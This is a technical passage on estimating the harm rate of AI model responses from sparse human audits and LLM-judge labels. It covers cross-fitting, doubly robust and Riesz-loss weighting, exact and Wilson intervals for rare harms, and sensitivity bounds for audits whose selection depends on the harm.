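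With 1,000 external labels, double-dipping reduced the coverage of PPI++ from about 89% for both coefficients to 51% for income and 54% for night-time lights. The resulting intervals were about a third as wide as those from the 1,000 labels alone, so anyone who didn't know the true coefficients would have mistaken the failure for a large gain in precision. With 23,000 external labels, double-dipping did no visible harm, because the 1,000 reused labels had little influence on the model.

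An LLM judge that someone else trained is therefore less of a concern than a model that the company fits on its own few thousand audits. But cross-fitting protects only the steps inside the loop, and Song and colleagues warn that choosing features and tuning settings must also happen within the training folds. Cross-fitting also can't correct for a judge prompt that the company has already rewritten to match the audits, because every fold has then influenced the judge.

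### Using every audit twice

A simpler defence is to fit the model on half of the audits and use the other half for the correction, which is valid but wastes labels. Zrnic and Candès (*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) developed a cross-fitted version of PPI that uses every label for both purposes. They train, for example, ten models, each on nine tenths of the labels. They then average the predictions of all ten over the unlabelled data and correct this average using each model's errors on the tenth it was not trained on.

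The result is unbiased for the same reason as PPI, since each model's correction comes only from labels it did not train on. In estimating Amazon deforestation from satellite images and as few as 319 labelled plots, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than splitting the labels did. Its intervals also varied less from one random split to another.

The interval needs a further condition because the ten models share most of their training data, so their errors are related. Zrnic and Candès require the training method to be stable, meaning that models trained on different samples make increasingly similar predictions as the samples grow. The predictions can converge to wrong values. They estimate the variance by retraining the model on random subsets of the labels, 30 times in their simulations.

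Cross-prediction removes overfitting but assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample, so it does not correct for an unknown selection rule. Its intervals can also be about as wide as those from the labels alone, and sometimes wider, as Song and colleagues found when the features predicted house prices poorly.

### Estimating the weights directly

The estimator divides by the selection model's estimated probabilities, so a small error in a low probability can cause a large error in an audit's weight. Suppose a kind of response has a selection probability of 0.10%, so each audit should represent 1,000 responses. If the model estimates 0.05%, each audit represents 2,000. That error of 0.05 percentage points doubles the weight but looks tiny in a check of the model's accuracy.

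Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid the division by learning the weight itself. They use a method called Riesz loss, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. For audits drawn from a log, it means looking for the weight function β(X) that minimises

(1/N) × Σ [ Rᵢβ(Xᵢ)² − 2β(Xᵢ) ]

Among responses with the same record, the average of the bracket is πβ² − 2β. Its slope in β is 2πβ − 2, which is zero at β = 1/π. Minimizing the average therefore gives the right weight without the company having to estimate π.

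If β is a weighted sum of features, then at the minimum the weighted audits match the log on each feature. For example, if topic is a feature, medical responses make up the same share of the weighted audits as of the log. With only a handful of groups, simple counting gives the same weights. This method is more useful than counting for text, where two responses rarely have the same record and the weights must depend on many features at once.

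### A test with language model ratings

Guerdan and colleagues address a slightly harder problem than estimation from a single log. They have human ratings from one set of conversations and raters and want the average rating for a different set. Some raters also drop out before finishing, so the weights have to correct for both the change in population and the dropout.

The judge in their study is an LLM prompted to play a persona, rating a response as a person of a given age, sex, race and education would. The inputs to the outcome model are the judge's rating, the rater's characteristics and a 15-dimensional numerical summary of the text. They use five folds for cross-fitting.

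They compared eight methods on three datasets, one of them fully simulated. The other two started from real conversations:

- PRISM: 1,000 conversations, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. The ratings came from conversations on controversial topics, and the target was conversations without a set topic.
- DICES: 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of safety from 1 to 4. The ratings came from conversations with one type of harm, and the target was more complex ones with several types.

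The researchers varied how far the two populations differed, how many raters dropped out and how good the persona ratings were, with 40 trials for each setting. Average coverage of the 95% intervals was as follows:

| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| Weights alone | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 2% | 4% |
| RePPI | 66% | 40% |
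| Doubly robust, with separately estimated probabilities | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, with Riesz loss | 93% | 86% |

RePPI is a version of PPI that recalibrates the predictions with a flexible model but still assumes a random sample. The eighth method averages the persona ratings and had no coverage on either dataset.

On PRISM, PPI++ was off by only about one point on the 100-point scale, but its coverage was near zero because its intervals were only one point wide in total. The doubly robust method with Riesz loss succeeded because its error was smaller, at about half a point, and its intervals were wider, at 1.7 points. Using the weights alone gave an error of 25 points on PRISM, which shows how badly reweighting can fail when it has to rely on features of text.

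Riesz loss made the largest difference on DICES, where it raised average coverage from 32% to 86%, still well short of the nominal 95%. These averages combine easy and hard settings. On both PRISM and DICES, coverage reached 95% only when persona and human ratings had a correlation of at least about 0.65. When Guerdan and colleagues used real LLMs as personas on DICES, the highest correlation was 0.43, for GPT-5, but several of these models gave coverage comparable to that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

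### How far the test carries over to a harm log

In the PRISM results, GPT-5 wrote the ratings that the study treats as human, and the persona ratings were copies of these with added error. This is a fair test of the statistics, since the researchers needed to know the true average, but it doesn't show that an LLM's ratings predict those of real people. DICES has real human ratings, but most of its persona ratings were also copies of them with added error. A real judge's errors are more likely than this added error to cluster in particular kinds of content.

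The dropout was simulated too. The researchers used signs of difficulty, such as raters' own reports of how well they understood the task, to set dropout probabilities, then deleted ratings accordingly. They chose dropout rates similar to those in the original datasets, which lost 7% and 15% of raters. By contrast, 99.8% of the human labels in the invented log are missing. The ratings were also averages on a scale and varied considerably, whereas a harm rate of 0.2% depends on a handful of cases.

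In the appendix, Guerdan and colleagues report that different model settings worked better under different conditions, and that they presented results for a weaker model to "improve coverage" across a range of differences between the populations. They could measure coverage because they knew the true values. A company with one log and one set of audits cannot choose its model this way, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

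Hospital data offer a test in which the selection rule is more natural. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how well a medical prediction model would work in a new hospital when doctors have ordered the relevant laboratory test for only some patients. With real patient records but simulated outcomes and testing decisions, their doubly robust estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. When they used doctors' real testing decisions instead, the methods often disagreed, and nobody could tell which was right because the untested patients had no results to compare with.

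In further simulations, they let the selection depend on a variable that was missing from the records but affected the outcome. The doubly robust estimator was among the least biased methods when the variable's effect was mild or moderate, but the bias of every method they tried grew as the effect became stronger.

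## Very sparse audits and very few harmful cases

The results for doubly robust intervals assumed that the audited share of the log does not shrink towards zero. Textbooks usually state this as strict overlap, which requires every selection probability to stay above some fixed positive number, however large the log becomes. The theorems describe what happens as the log grows, so the number of audits must grow in proportion. Review teams don't expand that way. If traffic rises from one million to ten million responses and the team still audits 2,000, the average selection probability falls from 0.2% to 0.02%.

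Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021), in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean*, show what still holds when selection probabilities shrink towards zero across the whole log. They note that an earlier result by Kallus and Mao requires N times the square of the audited share to be large. In the invented log, that product is 1,000,000 × 0.002², or 4. Their own result requires only that N times the audited share be large, and this product is the number of audits, 2,000.

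### The effective number of audits

In their theory, precision depends on an effective number of audits:

n_eff = N / (mean of 1/π(X) over the log)

The standard error is proportional to 1/√n_eff, not 1/√N. For a random sample of 2,000 responses, 1/π is 500 for every response, so n_eff is 2,000. With unequal probabilities, n_eff is always lower than the expected number of audits, because the smallest probabilities dominate the mean of 1/π.

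Suppose 1% of the log is in Portuguese. Each of those responses has a one in 100,000 chance of an audit, and the reviewers spread their 2,000 audits evenly over the rest of the log. The mean of 1/π rises from 500 to about 1,490, so n_eff falls by two-thirds, to about 670.

The effective number, n_eff, can't replace the standard error, because it ignores how much the human labels vary from one kind of response to another. The best split of audits between flagged and unflagged responses has an n_eff of about 1,775, which is lower than for random auditing, but its standard error is much smaller. A low n_eff mainly indicates that reviewers have neglected part of the log.

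If the company knows the selection probabilities, Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual interval is valid in large samples under these conditions:

- Selection depends only on recorded features.
- The effective number of audits grows without limit.
- The outcome model settles down as audits accumulate, even if it settles on wrong predictions.
- For every kind of response, the variance of the human labels around the predictions stays between two fixed positive limits.
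- No small set of heavily weighted audits dominates the variance.

If the company has to estimate the probabilities, both models must approach the truth, and the earlier condition on the product of their errors applies with n_eff in place of n. If only one model is correct, the interval generally needs an adjustment. *The Decaying Missing-at-Random Framework* (Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic, 2023) changes how the two models are fitted so that one correct model is enough for a valid interval. That version was developed for treatment effects, and it limits how many features can matter in each model.

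The last two conditions in the list are harder to meet when harms are rare. The variance of the labels among unflagged responses is 0.0004, barely above zero. Finding one harmful response among the audited unflagged responses moves the estimate by 0.057 percentage points, which is more than the standard error of 0.051 percentage points.

### A selection model for small probabilities

Zhang and colleagues recommend a logistic model with the audited share π̄ built in:

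π(X) = π̄ exp(γ·X) / (1 + π̄ exp(γ·X))

Here X includes a constant, and the analyst takes π̄ from the response log before fitting γ. In an ordinary logistic regression, the intercept falls towards minus infinity as the audited share shrinks. Including log π̄ as a fixed offset keeps the coefficients at an ordinary size. When probabilities are small, a coefficient of 0.69 on medical topics means that medical responses were about twice as likely to be audited as similar responses on other topics. For a model with a few features, the relative error of the fitted probabilities shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of audits, so a longer response log doesn't reduce it unless it contains more audits.

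The model also shows how strong selection can be before the weights become useless. If selection depends on one normally distributed feature, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and with coefficient γ, the effective number of audits, n_eff, is roughly the actual number divided by exp(γ²). With 2,000 audits, n_eff is about 740 when γ is 1 and only 37 when γ is 2.

In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with about 100 labels, and selection followed this logistic model. The interval from the raw average of the labels had coverage of 0.2%. With a logistic selection model and a linear outcome model, both correct, coverage was 95.2%. When they wrongly assumed equal selection probabilities but kept the correct outcome model, coverage fell to 85%. These results are encouraging for 100 labels, but the outcomes were continuous, so every label carried some information, whereas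 nearly every label in a harm audit is zero.

*Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (Testa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. It also allows predictions from any black-box model to be used as an extra feature in both the outcome model and the selection model. In theory, the prediction adds nothing if it depends only on features already in X. An LLM judge reads the response, so its predictions should add a good deal to features such as language and length.

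Testa and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator can be more precise than the doubly robust one when both its models are correct. The loss of precision therefore comes from the sparse audits, and a better formula won't recover it. Testa and colleagues warn that the condition on heavily weighted audits becomes harder to meet as overlap shrinks, because the weights grow. Their sparsest simulations had one label for every 100 unlabelled cases, about five times the audited share of the invented log.

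### What happens when the audit misses the missed harms

In the best split, each unflagged audit has a weight of 567, and reviewers find only 0.7 missed harms on average, so the estimate moves in large steps. If the estimate for the flagged part is exactly right at 0.16%, the total estimate is 0.16% when reviewers find no missed harms, 0.217% when they find one and 0.273% when they find two, so it cannot equal the true rate of 0.20%.

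In the half of samples where the audit finds no unflagged harmful case, the estimate is too low. The standard error is also too small, because the formula takes the variance of the unflagged labels from the sample, where those labels are all zero. Only the flagged audits contribute to the standard error, which is then 0.018 percentage points, so a typical interval runs from 0.125% to 0.195% and misses the true rate. Over all samples, the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate about 71% of the time.

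*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Its method chooses each new case to label from all those that remain and updates its prediction model after every label. One test used 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent, and labeled 2.5% of the transactions. Over 1,000 repetitions, 95% intervals from three methods that used the model to guide selection had coverages of 64.6%, 82.0% and 63.4%, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling.

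All three methods mixed model-guided and uniform selection in equal parts, the same safeguard that Zrnic and Candès use against overconfident models. This mixing limits the weights but doesn't guarantee that a sample will include rare cases. The prediction model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples with none of these 39 frauds gave estimates and standard errors that were both too low. They excluded this dataset from their comparison of precision because a narrow interval isn't useful if it misses the true value.

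Their proof of validity allows the labelled share to shrink, provided every remaining case's chance of being labelled is at least a fixed fraction of what it would be under uniform sampling. The fraud study met this overlap condition, so meeting it does not guarantee that a particular sample is large enough.

### Trimming and capping the weights

A common way to limit extreme weights is capping, or truncation, which keeps every audit but sets a maximum weight. If the company caps the weights in the best split at 200, each unflagged harmful case that the audits find adds 0.02 points instead of 0.057, and the standard error falls from 0.051 to about 0.025 points. But the estimate averages 0.174% instead of 0.20%, because the capped audits are the ones that represent harm the judge missed. The typical total error is still smaller, so capping may suit a team that wants a stable monthly trend.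 However, the bias makes the model look safer than it is, and an interval around the capped estimate does not account for it.

Trimming removes the responses that had too little chance of an audit, which changes the quantity being estimated. In the Portuguese example, dropping that 1% of the log restores the effective number of audits to 2,000, but the estimated harm rate then covers only the other 99%. Without further assumptions, the dropped responses could all be harmless or all be harmful, which leaves the rate for the whole log uncertain by a percentage point. The company should report the trimmed rate with a description of what it left out, and ideally audit some of the Portuguese responses.

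Studies that compare two treatments sometimes use overlap weights, which favour cases that could plausibly have received either treatment. *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (2025) suggests considering them when some probabilities are extreme, and notes that they change the quantity estimated. Overlap weights would be a poor choice for sparse audits. Each audited case would get a weight of 1 − π instead of 1/π, and when every π is small, every weight is close to 1. The estimate is then close to the unweighted share of audited cases that are harmful, which is about 3% in the best split, or fifteen times the true rate.

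### Exact and Wilson intervals

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent draws are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The interval had zero width when a model got every question right or every question wrong. Bootstrap intervals also had coverage below 95%.

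Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But for rare harms, the number of harmful cases found matters more than the number of audits, so 1,752 audits with 0.7 expected harmful cases are a very small sample. A similar problem arises when few clusters have labels, as in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), where coverage fell to 88%.

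The Wilson interval avoids the collapse at zero by a small change. For each candidate rate, it computes the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. With k finds in n audits, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the ends are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval because many of its observed rates are close to zero. With no cases found among n checked items, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), which falls as n grows.

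The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. For an audit with k finds, the upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer finds is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more finds is 2.5%. Coverage is at least 95%, and often higher, whatever the true rate, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for that reason.

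For the 1,752 unflagged audits, the three methods give these intervals for the missed harm, in percentage points of the whole log. The true value is 0.040.

| Harmful finds | Estimate | Normal, cut off at zero | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.22 | 0 to 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.010 to 0.32 | 0.001 to 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0 to 0.27 | 0.031 to 0.41 | 0.014 to 0.41 |

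A company that only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% error on that side. If the audit finds no harmful responses, the limit is the rate that would produce this result 5% of the time, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Here it gives 0.17%, or about 1,700 missed harmful responses, when the log contains 400. The company has to choose a one-sided limit before it sees the count, because switching to one only after an empty audit would lower the coverage.

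Even if reviewers had also read all 6,590 flagged responses and knew that part of the harm rate exactly, the upper limit for the whole log would be 0.16% + 0.17%, or 0.33%. Lowering the limit on missed harm to 0.05 percentage points would require auditing about 6,000 unflagged responses and finding no harmful ones. With 400 missed harms in the log, reviewers would find none in an audit of that size only about 9% of the time.

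### Combining flagged and unflagged responses

The log's harm rate is the sum of two parts, one from flagged responses and one from unflagged responses, so the company needs an interval for the sum. Suppose reviewers find 60 harmful responses among the 248 flagged audits and none among the 1,752 unflagged ones. The simplest safe method computes a 97.5% exact interval for each part, then adds the lower ends and the upper ends. Each interval misses the true value at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval covers the true harm rate at least 95% of the time. The combined interval runs from 0.12% to 0.45%. It is wide because it allows for both parts being at the same end of their intervals at once.

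A shorter interval combines the distances as independent errors combine. If θ̂₁ and θ̂₀ are the flagged and unflagged parts of the estimate, and u₁ and u₀ are the upper ends of their separate 95% intervals, the upper end for the sum is

θ̂₁ + θ̂₀ + √( (u₁ − θ̂₁)² + (u₀ − θ̂₀)² )

and the lower end follows in the same way. With Wilson intervals for the parts, this gives 0.13% to 0.38%. In the invented log, its coverage is about 94%, compared with 71% for the normal interval. With exact intervals for the parts it is about 98%.

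Dividing the log into many groups can raise the upper limit on missed harm. Suppose the company splits the unflagged responses into ten equal groups, audits about 175 from each and finds no harm. Combining the ten groups' upper limits in this way allows 0.65 points of missed harm, three times as much as the single group did. When groups have the same selection probability, the company should pool their counts before computing the interval.

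### Weighted and doubly robust estimates with few finds

Counting the harmful cases found in each group works when all audits in a group have the same weight. With estimated probabilities, every audit can have a different weight, and no exact interval exists. The standard formula then computes the variance from the squared contributions of the sampled cases, the method that failed in the fraud data. *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* warns strongly against such "sandwich" formulas in small samples. In its simulations, they gave intervals that were too narrow, and could do so even with a doubly robust estimator and a correct outcome model.

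That study found that percentile bootstrap intervals, which take the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, work better for yes-or-no outcomes. But if the audit finds no harmful cases among those the judge didn't flag, every resample also has none, and the interval for missed harm has zero width. With one such case, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0.17 points, while the exact interval reaches 0.32. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) also notes that when weights are estimated and overlap is poor, the selection model may fail to converge in some resamples.

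*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests a simple fix that adds one or two successes and as many failures before resampling. The fix is meant for measures such as recall, where a typical value might be 0.8. For missed harm, even one added success is more than the number of cases the audit is expected to find, so the estimate would average 0.097 points instead of 0.040. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior has the same average, although the upper end of its interval is reasonable.

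The bootstrap-t interval recomputes the estimate and its standard error in each resample and uses the ratio of the two. In simulations with continuous outcomes and 500 observations, *Instability of inverse probability weighting methods* (2025) found that this interval had accurate coverage, while the normal interval's coverage was too low. However, if the audit finds only one harmful case that the judge did not flag, 37% of resamples leave it out. In those resamples, the standard error of the unflagged part is zero, and the ratio for that part is undefined.

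Empirical likelihood measures how much the analyst would have to reweight the observed audits to make their average equal a candidate rate, and rejects candidates that need too much reweighting. Its intervals can be asymmetric and never fall below zero. When the audits find one harmful case that the judge did not flag, the interval for missed harm is a sensible 0.003 to 0.25 percentage points. When they find none, no reweighting of zeros can produce a positive rate, so the interval again collapses to zero. The betting method of Gao and colleagues avoids this by allowing for the worst audit that could still occur, but its interval is wider.

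Computing the interval on a logarithmic scale and converting it back also keeps it above zero, but this method uses the same standard error. If the audit finds no harmful cases among those the judge left unflagged, and the estimate for the flagged part is exactly right, the interval runs from 0.128% to 0.199%, and its upper end is still just below the true rate.

Epidemiologists have a better method for known weights, because they face the same problem with age-adjusted death rates based on a few deaths. Fay and Feuer's gamma interval, from 1997, computes the upper limit as if there had been one more case, with the largest weight any case could have had. For 60 flagged finds and no unflagged ones, it gives 0.12% to 0.35%. But a single group with a very large weight, such as the Portuguese responses, raises the upper limit a lot even if nobody found harm there. The method also treats the weights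 as exact, so it would understate the uncertainty if they came from a fitted selection model.

An outcome model can't supply the missing information either. It would have to learn what missed harms look like from an average of 0.7 examples, so it will predict a rate near zero for almost every unflagged response, and the correction term will have the same large steps as before. Published tests give little guidance here. Chen and colleagues, for instance, simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, where even a modest audit contains plenty of both labels.

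The most direct remedy is to collect more harmful cases. Twelve monthly audits of the same design would include about 21,000 unflagged responses and find eight or nine missed harms on average. Pooling them gives a usable interval for the year's harm rate, though a sudden rise in the latest month could go unnoticed.

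## Audits whose selection depends on the harm itself

Pooling a year of audits makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the harm itself influences which responses people review. Audited responses will then differ from unaudited ones with the same record.

Users complain about responses that hurt or alarmed them, and support agents forward conversations to the safety team when they happen to notice something dangerous. Audits drawn from these reports contain too large a share of harmful responses, so the estimate is too high. If reviewers skip disturbing items, the estimate is too low. Suppose the company draws its audits at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, but reviewers skip half of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones. In the invented log, the estimate falls from 0.20% to about 0.11%.

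The log contains the text of every response, but we can't treat the support agent's decision as depending only on recorded data unless the outcome model can extract from that text everything the agent noticed. A model that could do this would be a nearly perfect judge, and the company would hardly need audits.

Privacy rules can also make audit selection depend on the harm. If reviewers may open only conversations whose users gave consent or sent feedback, the users' choices determine which conversations can be audited, and users often send feedback partly because of what the model said.

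### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their samples

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a study of emotional conversations in which Claude classified about 4.46 million randomly sampled conversations. For the human check, three raters labelled 100 conversations from users who had opted in to share data, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Their agreement with Claude ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the question. People who report bugs have usually seen something go wrong, so these conversations may not be typical.

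The 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues used to check Claude Opus 4.5 had passed through three filters, each with a different consequence:

- The researchers oversampled conversations that an initial classifier had rated severe. This is selection on a recorded feature, and weights could undo it.
- They kept only conversations in English. Other languages had no chance of selection, so the check provides no evidence about them.
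- All the conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This choice may depend on the harm, and weights on recorded features cannot undo that.

The direction of the bias from choosing audits by user ratings is hard to guess. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. A company that audited only thumbs-down conversations would probably see too few cases of false belief and too many of users acting against their values.

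Neither study used its human labels to correct the published rates, so the selection affects how far the judge's measured accuracy applies to the rest of the traffic.

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses a log that includes only traffic from users who consented to this use of their data, so selection begins before any audit. If people with sensitive problems opt out more often, the missing traffic may have a different harm rate, which no audit of the remaining log can measure. OpenAI's post on the method doesn't describe any human-labelled sample of conversations, so readers can't assess how such a sample was selected.

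### Why weighting cannot repair the estimate

In an earlier example, reviewers audited one in 100 of the unflagged harmful responses and one in 1,000 of the unflagged harmless ones. Suppose all unflagged responses have the same recorded features. The table compares the log from that example, A, with a log B in which reviewers chose responses at random but harm is ten times as common.

| | Audited (both logs) | Unaudited, log A | Unaudited, log B |
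|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 396 | 3,982 |
| Harmless | 993 | 992,017 | 988,431 |
| Total | 997 | 992,413 | 992,413 |

The company sees only the audited column and the totals, which are the same for both logs, so it cannot use them to determine whether the harm rate is 0.04% or 0.40%.

Weights based on recorded features are the same for all 997 audited responses, so the estimate is 4/997, or 0.40%, for either log. The right weights for log A would be 100 for a harmful response and 1,000 for a harmless one, but the company would have to know how many unaudited responses are harmful to estimate them. With more features, weighting could correct each topic's share of the audits, but not the excess of harmful responses within each topic.

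Double robustness doesn't help either. The outcome model estimates that 0.40% of the audited responses are harmful, and the selection model estimates that reviewers audited 0.1% of unflagged responses. Both models fit the data perfectly, but the doubly robust estimate for log A is still ten times too high.

The usual diagnostics compare the recorded features of audited and unaudited responses, which would match exactly here. Song and colleagues warn that reassuring results can create false confidence because they provide no direct evidence about whether selection depends on the outcome.

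They demonstrated the problem with the house-price data from their double-dipping test. They drew the labelled sample by giving locations above the 60th or 80th percentile of price a weight of 2, 5 or 10, and all others a weight of 1. They then ran the same regression as before with six methods, including PPI, PPI++, cross-fitted versions and an analysis of the labels alone.

All six gave biased results. The bias generally grew with the weight, but changing the price threshold had no clear effect. Some estimates were close to the true value, but Song and colleagues attribute this to coincidence.

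Their targets were regression coefficients, but the effect on a harm rate is easy to calculate. Suppose that, among responses with the same judge label in the invented log, the odds of being audited were 2, 5 or 10 times as high for a harmful response as for a harmless one. Even after correct weighting for the judge's label, the estimated harm rate would be about 0.34%, 0.61% or 0.90%, respectively.

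### Worst-case bounds

The safest remedy is to assume nothing about the unaudited responses. At one extreme they are all harmless, and at the other they are all harmful. If reviewers found H harmful responses in n audits, then

H/N ≤ θ ≤ H/N + (N − n)/N

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for customer ratings, following earlier work by the economist Charles Manski. The bounds are sharp, meaning that the data cannot justify a narrower range without further assumptions. With 61 harmful responses in 2,000 audits of the invented log, the bounds on the harm rate are 0.006% and 99.8%.

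Such bounds are useful only when few labels are missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models predict the answers of 430 people. Where a model gave no valid answer, the analysis set the error for that answer first to 0 and then to 1. The original intervals excluded zero in 117 comparisons, and 102 of these intervals still excluded zero under the bounds.

The same approach works for a random audit in which reviewers skipped a few items, but each skip matters more when harms are rare. In the best split of 2,000 audits, each unflagged audit represents 567 responses, so each one skipped widens the range by 0.057 percentage points. Four skips would widen it by more than the entire true harm rate, so the company should give skipped items to another reviewer.

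### Narrowing the bounds with the judge's labels

Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds with scores from an LLM that reads the customer's conversation. They assume that, among customers with the same true rating and recorded features, the score is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. They call such a score, which may be biased or very noisy, a "weak shadow variable".

Each guess about the missing ratings implies a distribution of LLM scores among the customers who left no rating. The LLM has scored those customers too, so the analyst can discard any guess whose implied distribution doesn't match their actual scores. The method's bounds are the lowest and highest average ratings among the remaining guesses. In tests that combined real customer-service dialogues with simulated data, the resulting intervals were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

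With a yes-or-no harm label and an informative yes-or-no judge, only one value of the harm rate remains possible. The assumption is then the same one that let the Rogan–Gladen estimator recover the true rate from complaint-driven audits, so this approach is just as sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate.

The assumption can easily fail. For example, a harmless but graphic answer about surgery might both trigger the judge and upset the user, so false alarms would be more common among the complaints than in the log. Chen and colleagues therefore include a sensitivity analysis that lets the odds of a missing rating vary with the score, up to a chosen factor. In the invented log, a factor of 1.1 turns the estimate of 0.20% into a range from 0.13% to 0.26%, and a factor of about 1.3 brings the lower end to zero.

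They advise prompting the LLM to assess the quality of the service and leaving out personal histories, which may predict who responds. For a harm judge, this means assessing the response rather than the user. The assumption also fails if the company uses the judge's labels to choose audits, unless it first corrects for that choice using known selection probabilities.

### Limiting the strength of the selection

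Worst-case bounds allow harm to be thousands of times as common among unaudited responses as among audited ones. A sensitivity analysis sets a limit, Γ, on how different the two groups can be. If a group's harm rate is p, its odds of harm are p/(1 − p). For responses with the same record, the analysis assumes that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of harm if unaudited) / (odds of harm if audited) ≤ Γ

When Γ is 1, selection depends only on recorded features. As Γ grows, the range approaches the worst-case bounds. The odds of an audit can also differ by at most a factor of Γ between harmful and harmless responses with the same record. In log A, that factor is about 10.

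Suppose the audits of the invented log show harm rates of 24.3% among flagged responses and 0.040% among unflagged ones, and the company chooses Γ = 2. The odds of harm for flagged responses are 0.32. Doubling them gives a harm rate of 39.1%, and halving them gives 13.8%. For unflagged responses, the same steps give 0.080% and 0.020%. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives an overall harm rate between 0.11% and 0.34%. The audited responses are too small a share of the log to visibly change this range.

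| Γ | Range for the harm rate, before sampling error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% |
| 1.5 | 0.14% to 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.11% to 0.34% |
| 3.5 | 0.07% to 0.49% |
| 10 | 0.02% to 0.90% |

Sampling error widens these ranges. With 60 harmful responses among 248 flagged audits and none among 1,752 unflagged ones, the interval based on Wilson limits runs from 0.13% to 0.38%. Doubling and halving the odds in that calculation widens the interval to 0.07% to 0.69%.

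Knowing the direction of the selection can remove half of the range. If users' complaints can only make harmful responses more likely to be audited, the audited rates are either correct or too high, and the range for Γ = 2 is 0.11% to 0.20%. This narrower range doesn't apply if reviewers also skip disturbing responses, since that could make harmful responses less likely to be audited.

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) shows how to report such an analysis. Some of its pathologists did not annotate every image region, so the study shifts the log odds of the missing labels from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, which corresponds to values of Γ up to 7.4, and recalculates the results at each step. Readers can then use the results for whichever value they find plausible.

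### Making a decision without a single estimate

Economists and computer scientists call this problem "selective labels". A bank, for example, observes repayment only for the applicants it lends to. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask which algorithms offer the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing in this way. The data determine a single answer if selection depends only on recorded features and there is overlap, but only a range of possible answers if selection is unrestricted.

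Such a range can still be enough to make a decision. Liu and colleagues show this for certain measures of accuracy and fairness. If the current algorithm would not be among the best available under any possible values of the missing labels, they can construct one that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair, whatever those values are.

Suppose a company will release a model only if its harm rate is below 0.5%. In the invented log, the range stays below that threshold until Γ reaches about 3.6. The company can report this number and ask whether selection that strong is plausible, instead of defending one exact value of Γ.

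### Can anyone know Γ?

Γ cannot be estimated from the audits. A company that wants to report a low harm rate can therefore choose a low Γ, while a cautious company that chooses a high one may get a range too wide to use. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found that realistic violations of the usual assumptions could make bounds on fairness measures too wide to be informative. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) bounds the bias from an unrecorded feature using how strongly it affects selection and the outcome. The paper states that this does not show how plausible any assumed strength is.

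The best reply is to benchmark Γ against features the company recorded. In the earlier medical example, half of the audited unflagged responses were about medicine, compared with 10% of all unflagged responses. If the log had not recorded topic, the company would have estimated a harm rate of 0.12% instead of 0.040%, a ratio of 3. The company can repeat this calculation for other recorded features, leaving out one at a time. It can then argue that an unrecorded feature is unlikely to matter more than the strongest recorded one.

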